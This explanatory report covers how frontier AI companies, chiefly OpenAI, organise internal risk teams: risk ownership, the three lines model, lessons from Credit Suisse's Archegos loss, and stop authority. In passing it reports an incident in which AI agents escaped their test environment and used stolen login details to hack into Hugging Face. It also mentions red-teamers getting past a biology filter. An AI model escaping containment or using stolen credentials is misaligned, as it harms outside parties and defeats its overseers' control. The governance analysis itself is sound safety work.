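# Internal risk teams in AI companies: giving them authority and rewarding careful work

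## What internal risk teams do, and why companies tend not to reward them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each employs people to find out whether its own new models are dangerous, and to say so before the company trains a model further, lets staff use it or releases it to the public. These groups go by various names (safety, preparedness, safeguards, red team), and their work overlaps with computer security and with what the industry calls responsible AI, an older field concerned with issues such as fairness and privacy.

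The harms these teams assess range from the everyday to the catastrophic. Misuse means that someone uses a model to do damage. Companies worry most about weapons and cyberattacks. A model might guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot easily stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed a mild case, in which a large group of its AI agents (models that take actions on a computer) escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Harm to users is far more common, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical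 advice or encourages someone in a mental crisis.

The work usually begins with tests. Testers may check whether a model could help with a biological weapon by asking it questions that only a trained virologist could answer, or by comparing how far novices get on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. Red-teamers try to get the model to do things it should refuse. The team also assesses safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. It looks at how long a skilled attacker needs to get past them and what the attacker can do then. The team writes up the results for executives and for a public document that accompanies the model, and advises whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or wait.

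At OpenAI, such reports go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the relevant passage of the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. In that passage, OpenAI promises to document the reports and the group's decision and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results.

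Banks and heavy industry have terms for this work. A risk owner is the named person answerable for keeping one risk within its agreed limit. For the risk that customers use a model to break into computers, that could be the executive in charge of the product. The risk function is the staff who set risk standards, challenge the risk owners and report on risk, but do not build or sell the product. It therefore excludes anyone who does safety work inside the research or product group whose output they test. The three lines model, a common scheme for dividing these jobs, depends on this separation.

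Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company applies safeguards. If a model would answer 400 of 1,000 dangerous requests and a filter catches 396 of those, the residual risk comes from the four it misses and any dangerous requests the testers did not think to try. Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. Risk culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in a company notice, discuss and act on risk. It affects, for instance, whether an engineer mentions an odd test result and how colleagues treat her if it delays a launch.

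### Why prevention earns so little credit

Suppose a company makes 100 releases a year, counting updates and new features, and each carries a 1 in 200 chance of serious failure. The company hires reviewers who halve that chance to 1 in 400. If the releases are independent, the probability of a year with no serious failure is about 61% without the reviewers (0.995^100) and about 78% with them (0.9975^100).

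A clean year is therefore the most likely outcome with or without reviewers. If one such company has reviewers and another doesn't, neither has a failure in 47% of years. In 13% of years, only the company with reviewers has a failure, and an executive comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the other company was safer. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the reviewers halve the risk or do nothing. After one clean year, they should be only 56% confident that the reviewers halve it. Even when the reviewers do halve the risk, reaching 95% confidence would take close to forty years on average. If reviewers got a bonus for every clean year, useless ones would get it about three years in five.

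The costs of review show up at once. If review adds three days to each release, for a total of 300 days of delay a year, a product manager can say what each of those days cost. If it also prevents one serious failure every four years on average, and each failure would cost $200 million, it saves the company $50 million a year, but that saving consists of losses that never happen.

Real releases make the record even harder to learn from. They share models and code, so one flaw can affect many of them at once, and failures come in clusters with long gaps between them. The flaws that reviewers find are another kind of evidence. But when a flaw is fixed before release, nobody sees what it would have done, and a product team under pressure can easily believe that it would have done nothing.

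The yearly record is almost useless for judging whether reviewers reduce tail risk. If the chance of failure is as low as 1 in 10,000 per release, the probability of a year without failures is about 99% with or without the reviewers. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion does $1 trillion of damage, it loses $100 billion and other people bear the rest.

### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

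*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), an essay by Vojta Kovarik on the forum LessWrong, starts from that ceiling. Kovarik argues that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company that follows only its financial interests, because either leaves it worth nothing. He imagines such a company choosing between two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to reduce the company's market share by 20%. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, A lowers its expected value by 10% and B lowers it by 20%, so the company should choose A even though A benefits no one.

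But companies consist of people, and nearly all of those people would prefer B. Most of the essay is about how a company might take A anyway. Pay is the obvious means, but Kovarik wants mechanisms that work even on people money would not persuade.

Selective hiring can leave a company with staff who underestimate risk. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but people's estimates vary widely. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the work acceptable, its staff will sincerely but mistakenly believe the work is fine. No one has to lie, and this can happen without planning because people with high estimates may not apply. A company could also select for people who are reluctant to speak up.

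Dismissal works differently, because it creates a coordination problem. Suppose every employee opposes A and the company fires whoever objects. Each employee can reason that if they object, they will lose their job and a replacement will do A anyway. Complying therefore looks rational to each of them unless they can act together and get likely replacements to join them. Kovarik still advises people to refuse, because dismissals also hurt the company by causing delay and probably leaving it with a less skilled replacement.

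Compartmentalised information can also keep a company from recognising a danger. If recognising it takes three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each hold one, nobody will. Kovarik adds, half joking, that a company could even keep a dedicated team that knows about the risk, provided it isolated the team and fired its members before they made friends. Underfunding the team, or letting a culture develop in which its members leave on their own, would have the same effect. This possibility is uncomfortable for anyone setting up a risk team, because from outside such a team looks much like an effective one.

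Kovarik offers these mechanisms as an existence proof, showing that good employees do not guarantee a responsible company. The essay does not show how strong any of the mechanisms is, and Kovarik says that, for all outsiders know, the overall effect of such dynamics inside companies could be towards responsible behaviour. One commenter's objection seems at least as important as the listed mechanisms. Many employees accept a risky course because they think their company would use its power better than the rival that would replace it. That reasoning may be sound in a given case, but people at several competing companies believe it about their own employer, and they cannot all be right.

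The most informative reply came from leogao, a commenter who works at OpenAI. Leogao thought selective hiring was "very real". Many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and those who join and care a great deal often leave, largely because of stress. Leogao also thought resources mattered, since staff win promotion and budget by doing things that are obviously useful to the company. Work on alignment (making models act as people intend) gets a large boost if its backers can argue that it improves capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current product. Leogao thought this explained why so much alignment work concerns present models rather than more powerful future ones.

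Compartmentalisation seemed minor to leogao. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and at that rate of growth teams fail to talk to each other even if nobody intends it. People also don't really get fired for caring about extinction, leogao wrote. The one arguable case was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, and the circumstances were complicated. The people who left had mostly felt sidelined.

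This is one employee's guess, and leogao labels it as such, but it draws on closer knowledge than the essay does. Two later events bear on it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan, the company said that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason given was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Kovarik's coordination problem arises either way if colleagues think they could be fired for objecting, and the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal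 had had a chilling effect.

Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not take extinction from advanced AI seriously. A year later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. Two dozen accounts are weak evidence of what most people think in companies with thousands of employees, but they make it harder to suppose that hiring has filtered out everyone who worries.

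### What people in these jobs report

Researchers have been interviewing people in jobs similar to internal risk work for some years, and later studies often start from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). It dates from before frontier companies published safety frameworks, when the typical subject was a biased algorithm. The researchers spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 were current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Many others declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The people who agreed to talk may not be typical, though it is hard to say in which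 direction they differ.

The interviewees met little open hostility, and colleagues said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers lacked authority and had to persuade each team afresh, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". Leadership set launch dates and product managers controlled time and money. When a recommendation threatened the launch date, the date tended to take priority. Recommendations also tended to arrive late, because product teams often asked for a review only after the model was trained, when changes were expensive. The ethics workers had a much better experience when they came in at the design stage.

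Metrics made things worse, because companies made decisions based on a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and judged people by their contribution to them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such proof. This is the same difficulty as with the 100 releases, and here the reviewers had the burden of proof. Engineers who received a toolkit for measuring fairness would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

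Reorganisations undid what persuasion had achieved. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. People who have no formal power and work through personal relationships lose most of their influence when a company reorganises. The work also carried considerable personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms. Six answered, and one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

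Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners that had appeared by August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The count shows how widespread the complaint is, not how severe, and most of the studies rely on interviews. The review also records improvement since 2023, with more companies creating specialised posts and routine procedures, and a few counting good documentation when they measure employees' performance.

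*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) covers work closer to what frontier risk teams do. It draws on interviews with 17 people in or near red-teaming in China. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing that sometimes started just before public release. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the attackers should let the defending team win because it would save trouble later. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

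David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI before he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he complains more about culture than about any missing rule, saying that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

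*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product roles in several countries. Most of them worked with generative AI in ordinary businesses, so their answers apply to frontier companies only by analogy. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity on what responsible use looks like, 37% named a lack of incentives, and only 14% had done any adversarial testing. One interviewee, who wanted a promotion and could not get it without shipping, said it would be a disaster for a company to stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed.

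Smith and colleagues then compared practices across workplaces. Respondents who reported clear incentives had higher odds of carrying out audits, bias tests and adversarial tests. For habits that take little effort, such as protecting private data, incentives made no statistically significant difference. The odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high in workplaces with a written policy on generative AI as in those without one. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when a practice is common, and a single survey cannot show whether the policies led to testing or whether companies that were already careful did both. Still, the results fit the interviews, in which people did low-effort tasks on their own initiative and more demanding ones when somebody above them had made those tasks part of the job.

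The ethics workers in Ali's 2023 study saw the product manager as the person who decides. But the product managers in Smith and colleagues' study saw themselves as upholding standards that others had set, and some assumed that a different team had already checked the product. One said he was "just trusting" that his colleagues had approved the tool as responsible. If each group assumes the decision belongs to the other, a company can release a dangerous product without anyone having accepted the risk.

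## Deciding who is responsible for each risk

Banks make responsibility for risks clear with a written list of names. An AI company can do the same by listing its risks, naming one owner for each, assigning some people to challenge the owner and others to check both, and writing down who settles disputes. It should do this before a release is pending, because once there is a launch date, people argue about the launch instead of about who should decide.

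### From a list of risks to a list of names

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control. Severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

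These categories are too broad to assign to individuals. Loss of control covers both an agent that breaks out of a test environment during training and a released model that evades a customer's controls, and different people can prevent each. It helps to split the categories by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards this way: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Four categories and three stages give twelve entries. The company adds everyday harms such as bad medical advice, and the list is still short enough for one person to read in a sitting.

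The owner of an entry should be someone who can change what creates the risk. A biologist who understands the danger but cannot delay a launch or pay for a better filter does not own the risk, even if she is called its owner. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends copying financial institutions, where one person for each type of risk keeps up with new threats and these people meet regularly as a committee. This was not standard practice in AI as of April 2025. Keeping up with a risk is a different job from answering for it, so a company that names an owner should make clear which job it means.

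Each risk should have one named person responsible for it, because two owners could each leave the problem to the other. The section on responsibility in OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. Naming legal entities may be what a regulator needs, but an engineer with a worrying test result needs a person to contact. For more detail on who governs deployment, the section refers readers to an older document.

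OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company settles disputes. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A rule for settling disputes also has to cover the time before anyone decides, because if a release can go ahead during a dispute, whoever wants it can get their way by answering slowly.

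### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual scheme for assigning the challengers and checkers. It appeared in financial regulation around 2000, though its origin is unclear, and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a widely used version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

The people who make and sell the product are the first line, and managing its risks is part of their job. The second line is the risk function, which supplies expertise the first line lacks and monitors and challenges how the first line manages risk. Both lines are part of management and ultimately answer to the chief executive. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board. Most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who does not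 work for those executives.

In an AI company, the first line is the research and product staff. Responsibility starts with research project leads and product managers and rises to a single executive, such as the chief scientist or the chief technology officer. These people test the model for dangerous capabilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, limit who can use it and protect it from theft. They also report to the board on how much risk remains.

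The second line consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Lawyers are in the second line if they only advise on what the law requires, but in the first if their job is to make the company comply.

Safety teams are harder to assign to a line. They have the expertise that a second-line risk function needs, but technical safety, ethics and policy staff rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and many of them build safeguards that go into the product. Someone who built a filter is badly placed to challenge the claim that it works. A company that wants safety researchers in its second line has to move them out of the group whose work they test and tell them that their job has changed.

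In 2023 the large technology companies had internal auditors, but they mostly ignored the risks that AI poses to society. Smaller AI developers generally had no internal audit. An ethics board can do some of the work of internal audit if it is independent of management.

Critics object that the model duplicates work, since three groups looking at the same risk cost more than one and the extra layers slow everyone down. For a risk that could kill thousands of people, though, some overlap is better than a gap, and a company can choose where to have it. Two teams unknowingly running the same test is wasteful, but having a second team repeat a few of the first team's results gives people reason to believe the first team's work.

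A more serious objection is that the first line may leave risk to the other lines. If a company has a risk function, a product manager can reasonably think that risk is that function's job, much as some of Smith and colleagues' interviewees did. Under the model, the first line still owns the risk whether or not the risk function objects. How well this works in practice probably depends on what happens after a failure. If the company questions only the reviewers, product managers will conclude that the reviewers owned the risk.

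Banks also found that second-line staff grew too close to the people they were supposed to challenge, lacked the skill to challenge them, or did not realise they saw only what the first line chose to show them. Direct access to raw test results helps with the last problem.

There seem to be no good studies of whether the model reduces risk, which makes it harder to recommend. It is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But popularity is only weak evidence that it works. Scandals at companies that had all three lines don't count for much against it either, since those companies may have set the lines up badly. The main reason to use the model in an AI company is that it forces someone to write down who is responsible for each risk and notice where nobody is.

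### An example: a model that might help make a biological weapon

A hypothetical company of 500 people is about to release a new model. Its risk function has eight staff, including one biologist, and its internal audit team has two. The board has barred the company from releasing a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, unless safeguards bring the residual risk within a stated limit. This threshold resembles the middle of the three tiers in OpenAI's framework, which measures such help against the tools available in 2021. The company assigns responsibility as follows.

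| Who | Responsible for | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Owning the risk that a customer uses the model to make a biological weapon | Hand the risk to the reviewers |
| Biologists in the research group | Running the tests | Show results to the head of product first |
| Chief risk officer and staff | Setting the test standard, challenging the owner's case | Design the safeguards they assess |
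| Chief executive | Settling disputes in writing within five working days | Let the release proceed in the meantime |
| Board's risk committee | Setting the limit, hearing the chief risk officer directly | Rely on the owner's summary alone |
| Internal audit | Checking that everyone above did their part | Take part in the decision |

The head of security is separately responsible for the risk that someone steals the model, because a filter on the company's service has no effect on a stolen copy.

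The biologists run a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in task. Nine of 30 succeed with the model, and 4 of 30 succeed without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in ten. The trial therefore doesn't show that the model helps, but it doesn't rule that out either. The biologists send the raw data to the head of product and the chief risk officer at the same time.

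OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, and the company in the example has made this its policy. The head of product must therefore act as though the model does help. She proposes a filter on dangerous biology questions and argues in writing that the remaining risk is within the limit.

The chief risk officer's biologist reads the case and finds that the trial used a version of the model from before the last month of training. Because one biologist cannot cover the whole field, the chief risk officer also hires outside red-teamers, who get past the filter in a day. He wants a better filter and a larger trial of the final model, which would take six weeks. The head of product agrees to the new filter but thinks two more weeks of tests are enough.

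They take the disagreement to the chief executive, who sides with the head of product. The chief risk officer still objects and takes it to the board's risk committee before the release, with both sides' arguments. Suppose the committee agrees to two weeks, on condition that only verified laboratories can use the model for biology until the larger trial ends. Whether or not that is wise, everyone can see who accepted the risk and what they knew. Some months later, internal audit picks this release for review and checks whether the company released the same version it tested, and whether the committee saw the objection in the chief risk officer's own words.

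In a company of this size, people will have to do more than one job, but nobody should review their own work. If the only biologist in the risk function helped design the trial, somebody from outside has to review it.

### A central team, specialists in each team, or both

The example puts testers in the research group and challengers in a separate team. A company could instead put everybody who works on risk in one central team, or spread them all among the research and product teams.

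A central team is the easiest to make independent, since its members need not report to anyone who has to meet a launch date. It can also notice risks that are only visible when results from different subjects are considered together. For example, a model slightly below the limits for both cyberattacks and biology may be more worrying than it would seem from either result alone, if an attacker could use it to break into a laboratory's ordering system.

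Central teams lack knowledge of the product. They hear about a model late, as did the ethics workers Ali and colleagues studied, and learn only what its builders choose to tell them. Other teams may also resent waiting for a central team's review, or the central team may become isolated, like the one Kovarik imagined.

Specialists inside a research or product team know the model far better. They can suggest a change while it is still easy to make, and they hear about odd test results informally. But they usually report to the person whose launch they might delay, and can face the kind of pressure that one of Ren and colleagues' testers described. Each specialist also sees only one subject or product, so their standards diverge. The biologists may treat an unclear result as a warning while the security testers treat it as a pass, and nobody is in a position to compare them. A committee of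 specialists, like the one that finance uses, restores some of the overview, but its members still aren't independent if they all report to managers who want to ship.

In a mixed arrangement, specialists work inside the teams and run the tests, while a small central group sets the standards, keeps the list of owners, repeats some of the tests and reports separately to the top. This is the three lines model with the first two lines properly staffed. It can fail if specialists end up with two bosses who want different things, or if the central group shrinks until it only collects forms. The second failure is harder to spot because the organisation chart doesn't change. One sign of it is that the central group can no longer run a test without borrowing people from the team it is checking.

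No study seems to have compared the three arrangements in AI companies, so the choice rests on reasoning and on examples from elsewhere. The mixture looks best for a company large enough to staff it. A company too small for that should probably keep its specialists in the research group, because it can't hire outsiders who already know its model, and bring in independent reviewers for a few weeks as challengers.

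### OpenAI's reorganisation in July and August 2026

This reasoning can be tested against OpenAI, which set up a Preparedness team in 2023, a rare case of a dedicated risk management team at one of the smaller AI developers. Its task was to identify, forecast and quantify frontier capabilities and possible catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2025). Other teams researched safety and alignment or policed the use of the products. In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework still listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems as separate posts.

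On 10 July, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving. His departure followed a reorganisation that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described in a memo. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and head of alignment, would become vice-president of research and safety, and OpenAI's safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. Chen said OpenAI was making the change because it was training models much faster and release cycles had shortened. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

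In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

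An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this the next day, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

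Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate subjects. They differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists around those people, which partly depends on what counts as a team. If the subject leads share staff, standards and a regular meeting under Jain, OpenAI has something like a mixture. If they sit in separate groups and share only a boss, the Financial Times' description is fairer, and the overview depends on how much one executive can keep track of. The public statements do not show which is the case, and OpenAI's statement named no head of Preparedness.

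The change may well improve ownership of risks. AI Frontiers had recommended one named person per subject a year earlier, and a biologist who leads the work on biological risk probably understands it better than a generalist would. These leads own the risk, rather than only study it, if they can delay a release, but neither account says whether they can.

Who is right about the Preparedness team makes little difference to the question of independence. If the July reporting line still stood in August, the people testing OpenAI's models answered, through Jain, to an executive who also ran research. They would then fall outside a risk function as the three lines model defines it. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that when models arrive quickly, testers who work closely with the researchers learn about them sooner. That supports placing specialists in the research group, but it leaves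 open who challenges them. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee could do some of this, though a committee that relies on the same testers for its facts is limited in what it can challenge.

Turnover made this harder. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counted four departures by mid-August: Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier teams, Superalignment and Mission Alignment. At that rate, a list of risk owners goes out of date within weeks. A company can make it a rule that no reorganisation takes effect until every risk on the list has a new named owner and the old owner has handed over in writing.

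OpenAI changed its procedures again in September, this time for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring staff to document the safety of a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) before they continue it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, describes who does what. The senior leader of the run is responsible for the safety case, a written argument that the run is safe enough. Another team member writes a dissenting report, and the team running the training has to reply. The safety case then goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

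This gives each run an owner and someone assigned to disagree with the owner. The public accounts from the summer had left both roles unclear. The guidelines were still being put into practice at the time, and the reporting line may be their weak point. If Jain still reported to Glaese, and Glaese was the vice-president on the panel, then a manager and her subordinate held two of the three vetoes. The head of safety could still block a run that her boss wanted, but she would be opposing the person who decides her future at the company.

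## Giving the risk function the power to change decisions

A head of safety with a formal veto over training runs may never use it if the person she would have to overrule sets her pay, allocates her team's computing power and can replace her. A risk function can change decisions only if several arrangements support each other, and a company can have all of them in name only.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

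In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion because one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The bank's board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm held more than 80 interviews and presented its findings in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune. It bet on share prices through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a share and Archegos paid the bank any losses. Archegos deposited a percentage of each bet, called margin, as security. In 2019 the bank cut its standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. If Archegos stopped paying, the bank would bear any further losses beyond that 7.5%.

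Credit Suisse had all three lines of defense. The business that dealt with Archegos had its own risk unit, a separate credit risk department set limits on what the bank could lose through each client, and internal audit checked both. One limit capped the estimated loss from a default by Archegos at $20 million. By August 2020 the estimate was nearly $530 million. Another limit capped the loss in a simulated market crash at $250 million. The simulated loss reached $828 million in July 2020, and Archegos exceeded that limit almost every week from then until it collapsed.

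The credit risk department mostly responded by loosening the limits. In August 2020 the business proposed testing Archegos against a bad week instead of a severe crash, and credit risk agreed. Even under the milder test, Archegos was at almost twice the limit. In a review early in 2021, credit risk downgraded Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its $20 million limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed clients with that rating only $10 million. It also doubled the limit for the severe crash test. When credit risk suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin, the business refused because it feared losing the client. Archegos eventually put up $500 million.

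In mid-March, while Archegos ignored a proposal for stricter margin rules, the bank paid out $2.4 billion that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. Both the business's risk unit and the credit risk team approved the payments. The group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default.

The risk staff had a partial excuse, because the estimates behind the $20 million limit became erratic for many clients after the bank changed its model in January 2020, and people learned to discount them. But they trusted the crash test more, and it showed the same problem. Some of them also raised concerns. The analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the business's risk unit had lost the people with the courage to push back. Senior risk staff gave their junior colleagues little support.

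The lawyers wrote with hindsight and declined to estimate how much money earlier action would have saved. Archegos had probably misled the bank about its positions elsewhere. Still, the lawyers found plenty of committees, limits and warnings at Credit Suisse, but the risk staff lacked the ability, and in some cases the will, to make anyone act on them.

### Reporting line, board access and rank

A reporting line determines who can soften a risk officer's findings before anyone else reads them. If the chief risk officer reports to the head of product, who can ask for gentler wording in an early draft, nobody else will know about the change. Reporting to the chief executive prevents this, and NASA separated its technical authority from its project managers for a similar reason. The reporting line is only nominal if the risk officer and chief executive rarely meet, or if the chief executive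 passes every disagreement back to the head of product.

A separate reporting line is not enough to make risk staff independent. Credit Suisse's credit risk staff did not report to the business they checked, yet they adopted its arguments. They supported a temporary exception from a limit for Archegos, partly on the grounds that it was an important client. The bank also made one person chief risk officer of both the investment bank and the British subsidiaries that held the Archegos swaps, so the risk had one officer examining it instead of two independent ones.

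Direct access to the board helps when the chief executive wants to go ahead. It helps little if the risk officer can speak only when the chief executive puts the subject on the agenda, or if the warning is one line in a long set of papers. Several risk committees at Credit Suisse received papers that listed Archegos, with figures four to six weeks old. A committee set up to examine dangerous clients discussed Archegos twice, but it referred a case to more senior executives only if its members disagreed. They seldom challenged each other, so the case went no further.

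After the loss, the bank began introducing a rule that any large breach not fixed within five days goes to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee. This is better than a right to escalate because no one has to decide to make trouble. An AI company could apply the same rule to any test result that crosses a threshold without agreed safeguards. It could also have the directors speak with the chief risk officer alone at every meeting, so that a private conversation never looks like an accusation.

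Rank matters because junior people can be right and still lose the argument. When the head of a risk unit within one of Credit Suisse's businesses died in 2020, the bank replaced him with a salesman who had handled the Archegos account for years. The salesman had to learn risk management largely from his subordinates, and he remained the main contact for Archegos. Pay is a rough sign of rank and also affects who will take the job. A company can give someone the title of chief risk officer but leave them out of the meeting where executives set launch dates.

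### Computing power and information

AI risk teams need computing power as well as salaries. They may have to run a model many thousands of times to find a rare failure, or train it further to see what an attacker could get out of it. A head of research who allocates computing power can weaken a test by giving the team too little, without having to argue against the test.

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how vague a commitment of resources can be. The team researched ways to control AI much smarter than people. It wasn't a risk function, but like one, it depended on the company's leaders for computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July to the problem, over four years. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after both its leaders resigned.

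*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start.

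All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, the team's other leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Nobody seems to have published the share it received.

The promise was also so vague that it would have been hard to break. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the 20%. If the company had spread 20% of its 2023 computing power evenly over four years while its total doubled every year, the team would have received about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year.

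A usable promise of computing power would state a number of chip-hours per quarter, count only the risk function's own use and name the person who can reduce the allocation. The company should report any reduction to the board's risk committee. Small sums of money can matter too. At Credit Suisse, the business never funded a technical fix that would have cost about $150,000. The fix would have stopped margins from eroding as share prices rose, though clients would have had to agree to it.

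When a risk team can look up information itself, the people taking a risk can't choose what the team knows about it. Credit Suisse's credit risk team could see the total size of a client's portfolio in its systems but not the individual positions, and it had to ask the business to run any special test. In February 2021 the head of the business's own risk unit learned that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if the bank applied its existing margin rules to the swaps. The lawyers found no evidence that he told the credit risk team. He asked for milder rules, under which Archegos would owe about $1.3 billion, and in March the committee on dangerous clients decided to request $250 million if talks over those rules stalled. None of its members could later remember where that number came from.

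In an AI company, the risk team should have direct access to raw test results, the versions of a model saved during training, and a list of every training run. The list is easy to forget, but without it reviewers may not know which runs to ask about. Direct access is better than a right to request data, because each request shows the product team what the reviewers suspect and gives it a chance to delay. However, access does not guarantee that people will pay attention. Senior managers at Credit Suisse received weekly reports showing the bank's growing exposure to Archegos, but none remembered anyone pointing it out as a risk.

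### Stop authority and protection from dismissal

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, deployment or operation without the consent of the people running it. It prevents them from getting their way by carrying on during a dispute. Like other rights, it does little good if people are afraid to use it. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice and to end their swaps on any day. Its staff took comfort from these rights but did not use them, because they feared driving Archegos away.

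One remedy is to make stopping the default. When a model crosses a limit during training, the run pauses automatically, and a senior person has to sign off before it restarts. The reviewers then don't have to argue for a pause, and whoever signs off has visibly accepted the risk.

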